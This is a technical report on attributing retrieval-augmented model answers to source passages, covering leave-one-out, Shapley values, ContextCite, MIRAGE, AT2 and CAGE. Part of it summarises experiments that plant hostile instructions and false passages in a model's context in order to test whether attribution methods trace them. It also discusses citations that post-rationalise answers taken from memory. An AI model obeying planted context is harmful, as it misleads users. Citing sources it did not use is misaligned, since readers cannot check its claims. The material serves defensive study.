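# Explaining the answers of language models that use retrieved documents: attribution, rationales, counterfactual tests and internal analysis

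## What there is to explain in an answer based on retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system first fetches passages relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer with those passages in its input. Without these passages, the model can draw only on its parametric memory, meaning what it learned in training. That memory goes out of date, and where it has gaps the model may well make something up and state it confidently. A RAG system can use a document written yesterday, and it can cite the document so that a reader can check the claim.

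Explaining an answer based on retrieved documents means saying why the model produced it. Model-agnostic methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers remove or alter a passage and compare the answers, or they ask the model for its reasons. With mechanistic methods, researchers examine the model's internal activity to try to find the components and pathways that caused the output. The two groups are often answering different questions, so it helps to specify what happens in a RAG system and which part of it needs explaining.

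The rest of this report uses a small invented example. A bridge opened in 1932, and a user asks a RAG system for the year. The system retrieves three passages. Passages A and B both give the year, and passage C is about the bridge's designer. The model answers "1932 [A]", citing passage A. With no passage in the input, the model assigns "1932" a probability of 0.30. The probability is 0.90 with either A or B alone and 0.92 with both. Adding passage C never changes the probability.

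### From question to cited answer

*Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard retrieval process. Before anyone asks a question, software splits a collection of documents into chunks, converts each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its content) and stores the vectors in a database. When a question arrives, the retriever converts it into a vector too and fetches the chunks that match best.

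Real systems vary in how they retrieve documents. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) split Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and put the page's title at the front of each chunk. For each question, they retrieved the 30 chunks ranked highest by BM25, an older formula that compares words instead of vectors. A slower neural ranker then reordered the 30, and the language model received the top five along with the question.

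The passage ranked sixth in such a list never reaches the model. If it had been the only passage with the bridge's opening year, the retriever would be at fault, and studying the language model would not fix the error. Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue on similar grounds in *From Models to Systems* that explanations should cover the whole system, including which tools it used and how they affected its behaviour.

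The passages that do get through become ordinary text in the prompt. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) used a typical prompt. It first instructed the model to use the document and cite it if it was relevant, to answer from its own knowledge without a citation if it was not, and to put the citation straight after the information. Then came a one-sentence document saying that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and a question asking for Uganda's capital. Nothing forces the model to use the document, because the model simply continues a single stretch of text containing the instructions, the document and the question.

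Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to cite in support of it. Wallat and colleagues regard these citations as unfaithful by design, since the search played no part in writing the answer. In other systems, the model writes the citations as part of the answer, and these may or may not reflect how the model produced the answer.

A language model writes from left to right, so in "1932 [A]" it writes the year before it chooses the citation marker, and the marker cannot have influenced the year. Some systems choose which documents to cite earlier. Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere that Wallat and colleagues tested, first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then writes an answer without citations, and then one with them. In either case, the year and the citation are separate outputs to explain, and an explanation of one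 need not explain the other.

### How a passage changes the next token

Nearly all of these models are transformers, and later sections need only a few of the parts that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

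P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

where z_w is the logit of token w and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The system picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. (Many models split a year into two or more tokens. The bridge example treats "1932" as one.)

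The same change can look quite different in logits and in probabilities. If the other logits stay fixed, adding x to the logit of "1932" multiplies its odds by exp(x). Raising its probability from 0.30 to 0.90 multiplies the odds by 21, from 3:7 to 9:1, which corresponds to an increase of about 3.0 in the logit. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.92, as when passage A is added to passage B, corresponds to an increase of about 0.25.

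Each token position in the model has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token itself. Each layer adds to this vector twice, once from its attention heads and once from an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer. An attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, then adds a transformed, weighted mixture of their vectors to the current position. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get the logits. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

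Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input, and the model predicts the next token from that position. For passage A to affect "1932", attention heads must carry information from A's tokens to the end of the prompt, perhaps in several steps. Researchers have compared MLP layers to a store of keys and values, in which a pattern in the input triggers stored content. However, there is no neat division in which attention supplies what came from the passages and MLP layers supply what came from memory. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, van Dort and Heuss found that both kinds of component shaped the decision to cite.

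Because of these additions, the logit of "1932" is, apart from a rescaling step, a sum with one term for the starting vector, one for each attention head and one for each MLP layer. Researchers can therefore read off each component's direct contribution. A component's term does not measure its indirect effects, however. For example, a head in layer 5 also changes what every later layer receives.

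### Four questions under one word

"Why did the model say 1932, and why did it cite A?" can mean at least four things.

It can mean asking whether the passage supports the statement. Anyone can check this by reading, and evaluators usually automate it with an entailment model, a separate classifier that judges whether one text implies another. Passages A and B support the statement, and C does not. The check doesn't involve the model that wrote the answer, so the result would be the same if a person had written "1932".

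It can also mean that the answer would change without the passage. In the bridge example, removing only A or only B leaves the probability of "1932" at 0.90, so the answer doesn't depend on either passage alone, although both support it. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.30, and the answer then stays "1932" only if no other year scores higher.

An answer can also depend on a passage that does not support it. Suppose the user had asked when the designer's best-known bridge opened. The model might need passage C to identify the bridge, even though the passage contains no date. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) measured this for questions that need two linked facts. On one model checkpoint, the linking passages affected the answer on 76% of items, and the model cited them on 30%. An entailment check would not flag the missing citations, because a linking passage does not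 imply the final answer.

Provenance is whether a statement came from a passage or from parametric memory, which is a different question from dependence. If the model still answers "1932" after every passage is removed, memory was enough to produce the answer, but the model may still have relied on the passages when it had them. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, accept that nobody can observe provenance directly, so they define it through an intervention in which they change the value in the passages and check which value the model reports. Their labels attribute each decided answer to either the passages or memory. Neither label quite fits the bridge example, because the model already leaned towards 1932 and the passages made it much more confident.

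The final question is how the model produced the output internally: which attention heads carried the year forward from A or B, which layers strengthened it, and whether the citation depended on any of the same components. Only this question is about mechanism in the strict sense.

Researchers use the word "attribution" for several of these, which causes some of the confusion. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it supports an output and contributive if it influenced the model to produce it. By contributive sources they mainly meant training data, but the distinction also applies to retrieved passages. Van Dort and Heuss similarly distinguish whether a source could support a claim from whether it caused the claim.

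Van Dort and Heuss also argue that input and output can never reveal the cause of an answer, because a model can write identical text from a document and from memory, and that researchers must therefore look inside the model. That seems right for a single answer but too strong as a general rule. Rerunning the model on changed passages, as Abbas and colleagues do, is a causal experiment that needs no access to the internals. However, it can't show how the model arrived at its answer internally, and a changed passage may contradict the model's memory, which puts the model in a different situation from one where the two agree.

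### Correct, faithful and plausible

Wallat and colleagues offer the definition of a good citation that most later work builds on. A citation that links a statement to a document is faithful if it meets all of these conditions:

- the document is among those the system retrieved as context;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document causally affects the statement.

A citation is correct if it meets the support condition. Correctness is therefore necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It also doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. If passage A misprinted the year as 1923 and the model repeated that year and cited A, the citation would be correct even though the answer was false.

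Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites both. If it took the answer from the first document, its citation of that document is faithful. If it took the answer from parametric memory and then found a document that agreed, the same citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same text either way. The citation of the night-life document rests only on the presence of the word "Berlin", so it is incorrect as well as unfaithful. An experiment in which they planted phrases in other documents led them to think that post-rationalisation is common.

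The hard part of the definition is "causally affects". It gives no clear verdict on "1932 [A]", because passage A has a large effect if B is absent and almost none if B is present. Wallat and colleagues partly anticipate this. In one of their proposed tests, someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, and the model should then change either its statement or how it arrives at it, for instance by turning to other evidence or to memory. Suppose a researcher changes the year in A and the model still answers "1932", now relying on B. The citation passes the test, but the researcher cannot tell from the answer text alone whether the model had used A before the change or ignored it all along. Oddly, the support condition also rules out a faithful citation to a linking passage that does not itself support the statement, even if the model would have failed without it.

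Some writers on RAG use "faithfulness" or "answer faithfulness" to mean that the documents support the answer, which this report calls correctness.

The other sense comes from research on explanations in general. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning) from plausibility (how convincing it is to people). They argue that human judges can measure only plausibility, because someone who could already see how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation.

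An explanation can also be useful without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Similarly, the citation in "1932 [A]" is a very plausible explanation, but it would look the same if the model had never used A.

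Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. That seems the right standard for RAG, where the same method may do well when one passage contains the answer and badly when two do.

### What an investigator can see

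Which of these questions someone can investigate depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses a common scale: black-box access to outputs, grey-box access to some internal information such as log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities), and white-box access to everything, including activations and gradients. A slightly simpler scale is useful for RAG: text only, token probabilities, and weights and activations.

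If a service returns only text, an investigator can still estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times, provided the service samples from the model's unmodified distribution. This works well for large effects. About a dozen answers per condition would usually be enough to distinguish a probability of 0.30 from one of 0.90, but distinguishing 0.90 from 0.92 with reasonable confidence takes more than 1,600. If the service returns token probabilities, one request per condition is enough to show the difference.

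Commercial providers do not reliably offer that second level. Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, described them as showing the chosen token's score alongside those of its top alternatives. A developer, J_Kvt, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two models returned none, though Gemini 2.5 Flash had.

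OpenAI's support for log-probabilities varies by model. Its reference page, *Create chat completion*, states that support for request options differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. In a thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. They could get the probability of the chosen token, but on several models a request for two or more alternatives returned a server error. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a compatibility layer that lets developers call Claude with OpenAI's software but ignores requests for log-probabilities.

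Outsiders can study weights and activations mainly in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. This is one reason most of the evidence in later sections comes from open models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. It is not known whether those findings hold for the much larger systems that most people use.

The distinction between model-agnostic and mechanistic methods does not match the levels of access they need. For example, feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, can be done in several ways. One is to delete a token and record the drop in probability. Another is to use gradients, which measure how fast the logit of "1932" changes as the vector of each input token changes, and this requires the weights. A third is to start from attention weights. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers generally consider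 raw attention weights unfaithful as explanations. Part of the reason is that an attention weight measures how strongly a head draws on a position but not the size of the vector it copies from there, so a head can put most of its weight on passage A and copy almost nothing from it.

Abbas and colleagues note that two attribution tools built for RAG, MIRAGE and PECoRe, also use model internals. These tools still produce scores over the input, which may show that A mattered more than C but don't explain how the model got from A to "1932". A method can therefore need full access to the model and still answer a question about inputs and outputs.

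Internal analysis also uses counterfactual tests. In activation patching, one of the main mechanistic tools, a researcher copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in the output. The logic is the same as deleting a passage and rerunning the model, except that the researcher intervenes on a component instead of the text. The method also has some of the same problems, because a component with a working backup can look unimportant for much the same reason that passage A does when passage B can replace it.

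## Scoring passages by removing them

The most direct way to find out whether a passage affected an answer is to remove the passage and run the model again. In the bridge example, this makes passage A look almost irrelevant, because B can replace it. Removal methods differ mainly in how they handle cases like this and in how many model runs they need.

### Choosing units and measuring the change

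An investigator first decides whether to remove whole passages, sentences or words. Removing whole passages suits questions about citations, while removing sentences or words shows which part of a passage affected the answer. Testing smaller units takes more computation, because five passages may contain 25 sentences and several hundred words.

In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) present MExGen, a framework that scores sentences first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) studied how useful such scores are to an observer once someone puts them into words. It applied MExGen to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, splitting only the highest-scoring sentence in each context.

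The investigator then fixes the answer. After each removal the model writes nothing new. It receives the original answer as text, and the investigator reads off the probability it assigns to that text. (Long answers have tiny probabilities, so researchers often work with logarithms.)

The value v(S) is this probability when the prompt contains the set S of passages. In the bridge example, v is 0.30 with no passage, 0.90 with A or B alone and 0.92 with both. Computing each value takes one call to the model, which uses fairly little compute because a transformer can score every token of an existing text in a single pass.

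The same procedure works for part of an answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores a single statement by keeping everything the model wrote before it. To explain the citation in "1932 [A]", an investigator would keep "1932" and measure only the probability of "[A]". Keeping earlier text can hide a passage's effect, though. If the model gives the year twice, the second mention may stay probable even with every passage removed, because the model can copy it from the first.

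When a service returns only text, the model has to write a new answer after each removal, and the investigator measures how closely the new answer resembles the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several measures of resemblance, including an entailment model and BERTScore, which matches two texts token by token using a language model's vectors. For a 306-million-parameter model that summarised news articles, the explanations based on BERTScore came closest to those based on log-probabilities.

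A one-word answer, however, can't change by degrees as a summary can. If the model always outputs its most likely answer, it will still write "1932" when A or B is removed, and perhaps when both are, so every passage may score zero.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Leave-one-out compares the full set of passages, N, with the same set minus one:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

With n passages this takes n + 1 calls, one for the full prompt and one for each removal. In the bridge example, A and B score 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02 each, and C scores 0.

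The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Imagine adding the passages to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order, and recording how much each one raises the probability of the answer when it arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

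The sum runs over every set S of passages that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in S arrive before i.

In the bridge example, passage C never changes the probability, so only the order of A and B matters. In half the orders, A is added before B and raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.90. In the other half, A is added after B and raises it from 0.90 to 0.92. The Shapley value of A is therefore ½(0.60 + 0.02) = 0.31, and B gets the same. These values add up to 0.62, the difference between the probability with all the passages (0.92) and with none (0.30). Shapley values always add up to this difference. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0.04, which leaves most of it unexplained.

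An exact Shapley calculation needs v for every possible set, which takes 2^n calls (8 for three passages, 64 for six and about a million for 20). This is practical for the short lists that many RAG systems retrieve. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies the Shapley value to such lists, with a separate score for each document and each output token. For longer lists, researchers sample e random orders and average over them, which takes about e × n calls.

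### ContextCite's linear approximation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues took a different approach, which is to fit a simple equation that predicts how the language model responds to removals. ContextCite gives each unit an even chance of staying in the prompt, records v, and repeats this with new random selections, typically 32 to 256 times. It then converts each probability p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), and fits

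logit v(S) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i x_i

where x_i is 1 if unit i was in the prompt and 0 if not. The weight w_i is the score of unit i. The logit is a better target than the probability itself because a straight line can run above 1 or below 0, and a probability can't.

The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ Σ_i |w_i|, that pushes small weights to exactly zero. This method, called the LASSO, works well when few units matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually, even in long contexts, only a handful of sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. In one of their examples, the context had 98 sentences and 32 calls were enough for a good fit, while leave-one-out would have needed 99.

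In a linear equation, a unit adds the same amount whatever else is in the prompt. This was roughly true in the 98-sentence example, where removing both of the sentences that drove the answer had about the same effect as the two separate removals combined, but it isn't true in the bridge example. Fitting the equation to all eight combinations of the three passages, without the penalty, gives A and B weights of 1.64 each and C a weight of zero. The equation then predicts a probability of 0.46 with no passage, where the true value is 0.30, and 0.82 with only one of A and B, where the true value is 0.90.

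Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores with two measures that later papers have adopted. The top-k log-probability drop is the fall in the log-probability of the answer after removing the k highest-scoring units:

log v(N) − log v(N without the top k)

A larger drop means the method found units with a larger joint effect. The linear datamodeling score tests all the scores together. To compute it, the evaluator draws new random sets of units, predicts each set's effect by adding up its units' scores, and takes the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the actual values of v.

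The ContextCite experiments used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several articles) and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). With only 32 calls to the model, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and text similarity. Averaged attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Llama-3-8B answered more accurately when it received only the highest-scoring sentences. When an attacker had planted an instruction in the context, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time.

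### When passages repeat each other

The methods give A such different scores because each measures the effect of a different change to the prompt. The table also includes a method that puts only one passage in the prompt at a time.

| Method | What the score for A measures | Bridge example | Calls for n passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Loss if only A disappears | 0.02 | n + 1 |
| Passage alone | Gain if A is the only passage | 0.60 | n + 1 |
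| Shapley value | Average gain over all orders of arrival | 0.31 | 2^n, or about e × n with e sampled orders |
| ContextCite | Average gain in logits, with each other passage present half the time | 1.64 | 32 to 256 |

The score of 0.02 is useful to an operator who wants to know whether the answer will change if A's publisher withdraws the document, but not to someone looking for the source of a false answer. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because the retrieved text included a joke from Reddit. If the prompt had contained two copies of the joke, leave-one-out might have given both a low score, because removing either copy would have left the other in place.

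*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) showed how poor the results can be. In one set of tests, they inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places in a long document. In another, they added five false passages per question to a RAG system's database and retrieved 50 texts. Generally, any one of the five was enough to produce the wrong answer. The table shows precision, the share of a method's reported passages that had been planted, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three datasets for each set of tests.

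| Method | Planted instructions | Planted false passages | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 | 19–464 |
| Shapley value (5 or 10 sampled orders) | 0.68–0.79 | 0.71–0.82 | 108–1,043 |
| ContextCite (500 calls) | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 | 102–648 |
| Passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 0.75–0.87 | 2–5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–645 |

Leave-one-out failed because removing one planted text left four others that supported the same answer. Each planted text then scores near zero, and small accidental effects of irrelevant passages can easily exceed that. Redundancy also lowers Shapley and ContextCite scores, though more slowly. If any one of five passages is enough to raise the answer's probability from 0 to 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/5. ContextCite's sampling leaves out all four of the others in only one prompt out of 16, so the average gain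 in probability from including a passage is 1/16.

Testing each passage alone (the fourth row of the table) did as well as Wang and colleagues' own method on planted instructions and nearly as well on false passages, with a small fraction of the computation. It did well because every planted text in these attacks worked alone. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the question is whether Alice is taller than Charlie. One text says that Alice is taller than Bob, and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither text supports the answer alone, so testing them one at a time would miss both.

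Suppose that in such a case the right answer has a probability of 0.90 with both texts and 0.10 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each text a score of 0.80, testing each text alone shows no gain, and each text's Shapley value is 0.40. The leave-one-out scores add up to 1.60, twice the total effect of 0.80, whereas in the bridge example they understated the total effect.

A single score per passage cannot distinguish these situations, but an interaction term can:

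I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

For the bridge this is 0.92 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.30 = −0.58, and the negative sign means the passages duplicate each other. For the question about heights it is +0.80, because the answer requires both texts. Testing every combination is difficult because a hundred sentences make 4,950 pairs and far more triples. *SPEX* (2025) finds the combinations that matter with a sparse Fourier transform, a technique for recovering a function from few measurements when only a few of its terms are large. According to its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), it was the first robust method of this kind to scale to about 1,000 inputs.

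Other work since 2024 addresses redundancy directly. In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) compare exact Shapley values for retrieved documents with approximations that need less computation, particularly where documents duplicate or complete one another. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds partial and near-duplicate copies of retrieved passages to prompts, as happens when a retriever returns overlapping chunks. It finds that methods based on the marginal effect of each passage fail on these prompts, and proposes an alternative called RISE.

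*MaxShapley* (2025) aims to share credit fairly among the sources behind an AI search answer, and it deals with overlap by changing what the Shapley value divides. It splits the answer into key points, rates how well each source supports each point, and defines the value of a set of sources as the weighted sum of the best rating for each point. Exact Shapley values are quick to compute for a function of this form. If A and B supported the date equally well, each would get half the credit. However, this credit measures how well a source supports the answer, not how much it influenced the model.

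### Reducing the number of calls

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, set out to make leave-one-out affordable for large models. They combined several shortcuts:

- Text that comes before the removed unit has not changed, so the software can reuse the model's internal computations for it. In theory this halves the work, and in practice the speedup was about 1.6 times.
- The software can remove whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only within the paragraphs that mattered.
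- A smaller model from the same family can score the large model's answer, either as a replacement or to narrow down the candidates.

They tested the last two shortcuts on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 70B. The score for removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. Sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with the large model's, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Together, the shortcuts could make the calculation 300 or more times faster, and the results still agreed with true leave-one-out scores better than those of other low-compute methods did.

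This shows only that the scores agree with leave-one-out, so a redundant passage still scores close to zero. The paragraph shortcut also depends on there being little redundancy. If A and B were sentences in one paragraph, removing the paragraph would lower the log-probability of "1932" by 1.12, but their separate scores would add up to 0.04. A small model may also not have stored a fact that the large one has, in which case removing the passage would affect the small model more.

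TracLLM combines Shapley values with a coarse-to-fine search. To find the K passages that contributed most, it divides the context into at most 2K groups, computes a Shapley value for each, keeps the K groups with the highest values and splits those in half. It repeats this until each group contains one passage. The number of calls grows with e × K × log n instead of e × n, which saves many calls if n is 200 and K is 5.

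Wang and colleagues also changed the averaging, because a passage that matters only alongside certain other passages gets a low average. They average only the largest gains, for example the top 20%. In the bridge example, A and B would each score 0.60. This method helps to find the passages responsible for an answer, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect.

They prove that if K is at least the number of responsible texts, the search finds those texts in two cases: when the model gives the answer only if all of them are present, and when it gives the answer if any one of them is present. The bridge example fits neither case if the model would also answer "1932" from memory.

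MExGen makes fewer calls by limiting which units it removes together. Its L-SHAP version computes a unit's Shapley value by removing only that unit and its close neighbours, leaving the rest of the text in place. Its C-LIME version fits a linear equation, as ContextCite does, but removes only a few units at a time and uses a fixed number of calls per unit, such as ten. Both can miss redundancy between passages. If B lies outside A's neighbourhood, L-SHAP never removes B when scoring A, so A scores 0.02. If C-LIME removes two of 20 passages at random, it removes both A and B on average once in 190 attempts.

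Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, keep leave-one-out's n + 1 calls but measure the change differently. Their method, ARC-JSD, compares the model's entire probability distribution over the next token with and without a sentence, at each position of the fixed answer. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P, M) = Σ_w P(w) log(P(w) / M(w)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Adding up the divergences over the answer's tokens gives the score of the sentence.

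This detects changes that don't show up in the probability of the chosen token, such as a shift among the alternatives. However, it doesn't show whether a passage made the answer more or less likely. A passage that gave a rival date would get a positive score from ARC-JSD but a negative leave-one-out score, because removing it would make "1932" more likely.

Li and colleagues compared how often ARC-JSD and ContextCite identified the relevant sentence, using Qwen2 models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Gemma2 models (2 and 9 billion). ARC-JSD was more accurate in all 12 comparisons, by 5 to 17 percentage points. On MuSiQue, where questions need several linked facts, ARC-JSD's accuracy with Qwen2-7B was 76.8%, compared with 60.3% for ContextCite. ContextCite used 256 calls per answer, while ARC-JSD needed about 95 on MuSiQue, whose contexts averaged 94 sentences.

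Redundancy probably explains why this result differs from that of Wang and colleagues, who found leave-one-out far worse than ContextCite. They planted five texts that could each produce the answer, while in ordinary question-answering datasets the crucial fact probably appears only once or twice. ARC-JSD still removes one sentence at a time, so it can give a low score to a sentence whose information is repeated elsewhere. In the bridge example, if all tokens other than "1932" are treated as one, removing A produces a divergence of 0.0006, and removing A and B together produces 0.22.

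### Scores from gradients and attention

An investigator who has the model's weights does not need to remove every unit. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that uses the model's gradients to produce citations. MIRAGE first runs the model with all the passages and with none, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two next-token distributions at each token of the answer. It then selects the tokens whose divergence is unusually large, by default more than one standard deviation above the answer's average.

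For each selected token y, MIRAGE finds the token y′ that the model would have written without the passages. It then computes the gradient of p(y) − p(y′) with respect to the vector of each token in the passages. A passage token's score is the length of its gradient. If the model would have written "1923" without the passages, the scores show which tokens shifted it from "1923" towards "1932". MIRAGE cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring tokens (either the top three or the top 5%). Each selected token requires two forward passes and one backward pass (the computation that yields gradients).

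The contrast causes a problem when memory and passages agree. If "1932" is also the model's first choice without any passage, then y and y′ are the same token, so the difference is zero and the formula gives zero for every score.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human judgements of support for 1,144 answers that a small multilingual model gave in five languages. With thresholds tuned on annotated examples, MIRAGE agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time on average. An 11-billion-parameter entailment model working on machine translations agreed 84.2% of the time. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, they graded the citations with an entailment model. Asking Zephyr 7B to cite its sources gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 30.6, and using MIRAGE instead raised it to 45.6. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the score rose only from 26.0 to 27.6.

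These tests measure correctness, meaning whether the cited document supports the answer. An example from Qi and colleagues shows how this differs from whether the document influenced the answer. Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, and cited a document that said the code stops a siren that has already gone off. MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count as a success because the document does not support the statement. But if Zephyr misread the document, the document did influence the answer, and a causal method should have found it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues present the ability to find misread passages as an advantage of ContextCite.

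Attention weights are cheaper still, since the model computes them anyway, but ContextCite's results with Phi-3-mini show that simply averaging them is unreliable. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, try to learn which attention heads to trust. Their method, AT2, scores a source as a weighted sum of the attention that it receives:

score(i) = Σ_h θ_h × Attn_h(i)

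Here Attn_h(i) is the attention from head h to source i while the model writes the answer, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the answer's tokens. The coefficients θ_h are the same for every question. The researchers made 32 random removals on each of 2,000 training examples and chose the coefficients that best predicted the effects.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite would need to score 2,000 answers at 32 passes each. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single pass. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's method with many removals, by both top-5 drop and linear datamodeling score. Coefficients learned from general instruction data worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 is therefore a good choice for a system that answers thousands of questions with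 one open model, but a poor one for investigating a single answer.

### Answers that pass through written reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, which makes the problem of fixed earlier text much worse. For the earlier question of when the designer's best-known bridge opened, such a model first uses passage C to write a sentence naming the bridge, then uses that sentence and passage A to answer "1932". Removing C but keeping that sentence may have almost no effect on the year.

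*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) solves this by passing scores back through the written steps. For each generated sentence, its framework, CAGE, uses an existing scoring method to score the influence of the prompt and of the model's earlier sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to one.

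In the example, the answer might take 0.6 of its influence from passage A and 0.4 from the sentence naming the bridge, which in turn takes 0.9 from C and 0.1 from A. CAGE gives C a score of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and A a score of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. Scoring the answer directly against the prompt would have given C nothing. With the influences in a matrix D, the general formula is

Y = D (I − D)⁻¹ = D + D² + D³ + …

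where I is the identity matrix and each power of D adds the paths with one more step.

Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to five scoring methods on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. One test used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and measured how evenly the scores covered the relevant sentences. CAGE improved on direct scoring in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. It also did better in every removal test they report for the word problems, a listing task and questions that combine several facts, though some differences were tiny.

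With this scaling, a passage that contains evidence against the answer cannot show a negative influence. Each sentence's influences must also add up to one, so the method attributes the whole answer to the prompt, even when the model mostly relied on what it learned in training.

### Problems with removal as a test

Removing text changes more than the information in the prompt. A sentence that begins "It opened in 1932" loses its meaning without the sentence before it. If the instructions require the model to answer from the documents and there are none, it may decline to answer, and the probability of "1932" would then be low even if the model had learned the year in training. Leave-one-out mostly avoids this problem when the units are passages, since removing one leaves a fairly normal prompt. The Shapley value, however, uses a prompt with no passages in every order.

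Researchers have tried several ways of removing a unit. ContextCite deletes the text. AT2 leaves it in place but blocks attention to it, so later tokens keep their positions. Walker and Ewetz compared several methods, including one that overwrites sentences with end-of-text tokens and another that keeps the prompt natural by replacing them with words predicted by a separate language model. The same passage can score differently under each method, so interpreting a score requires knowing which one was used.

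A more basic problem is that the usual quality measures also rely on removing text. Methods score well on the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score if they predict what happens when text is removed, and ContextCite and AT2 both learn from the results of such removals. These measures are useful for checking whether a method that needs less compute can stand in for many more removals, but they can't show whether removal captures what the model did with a passage.

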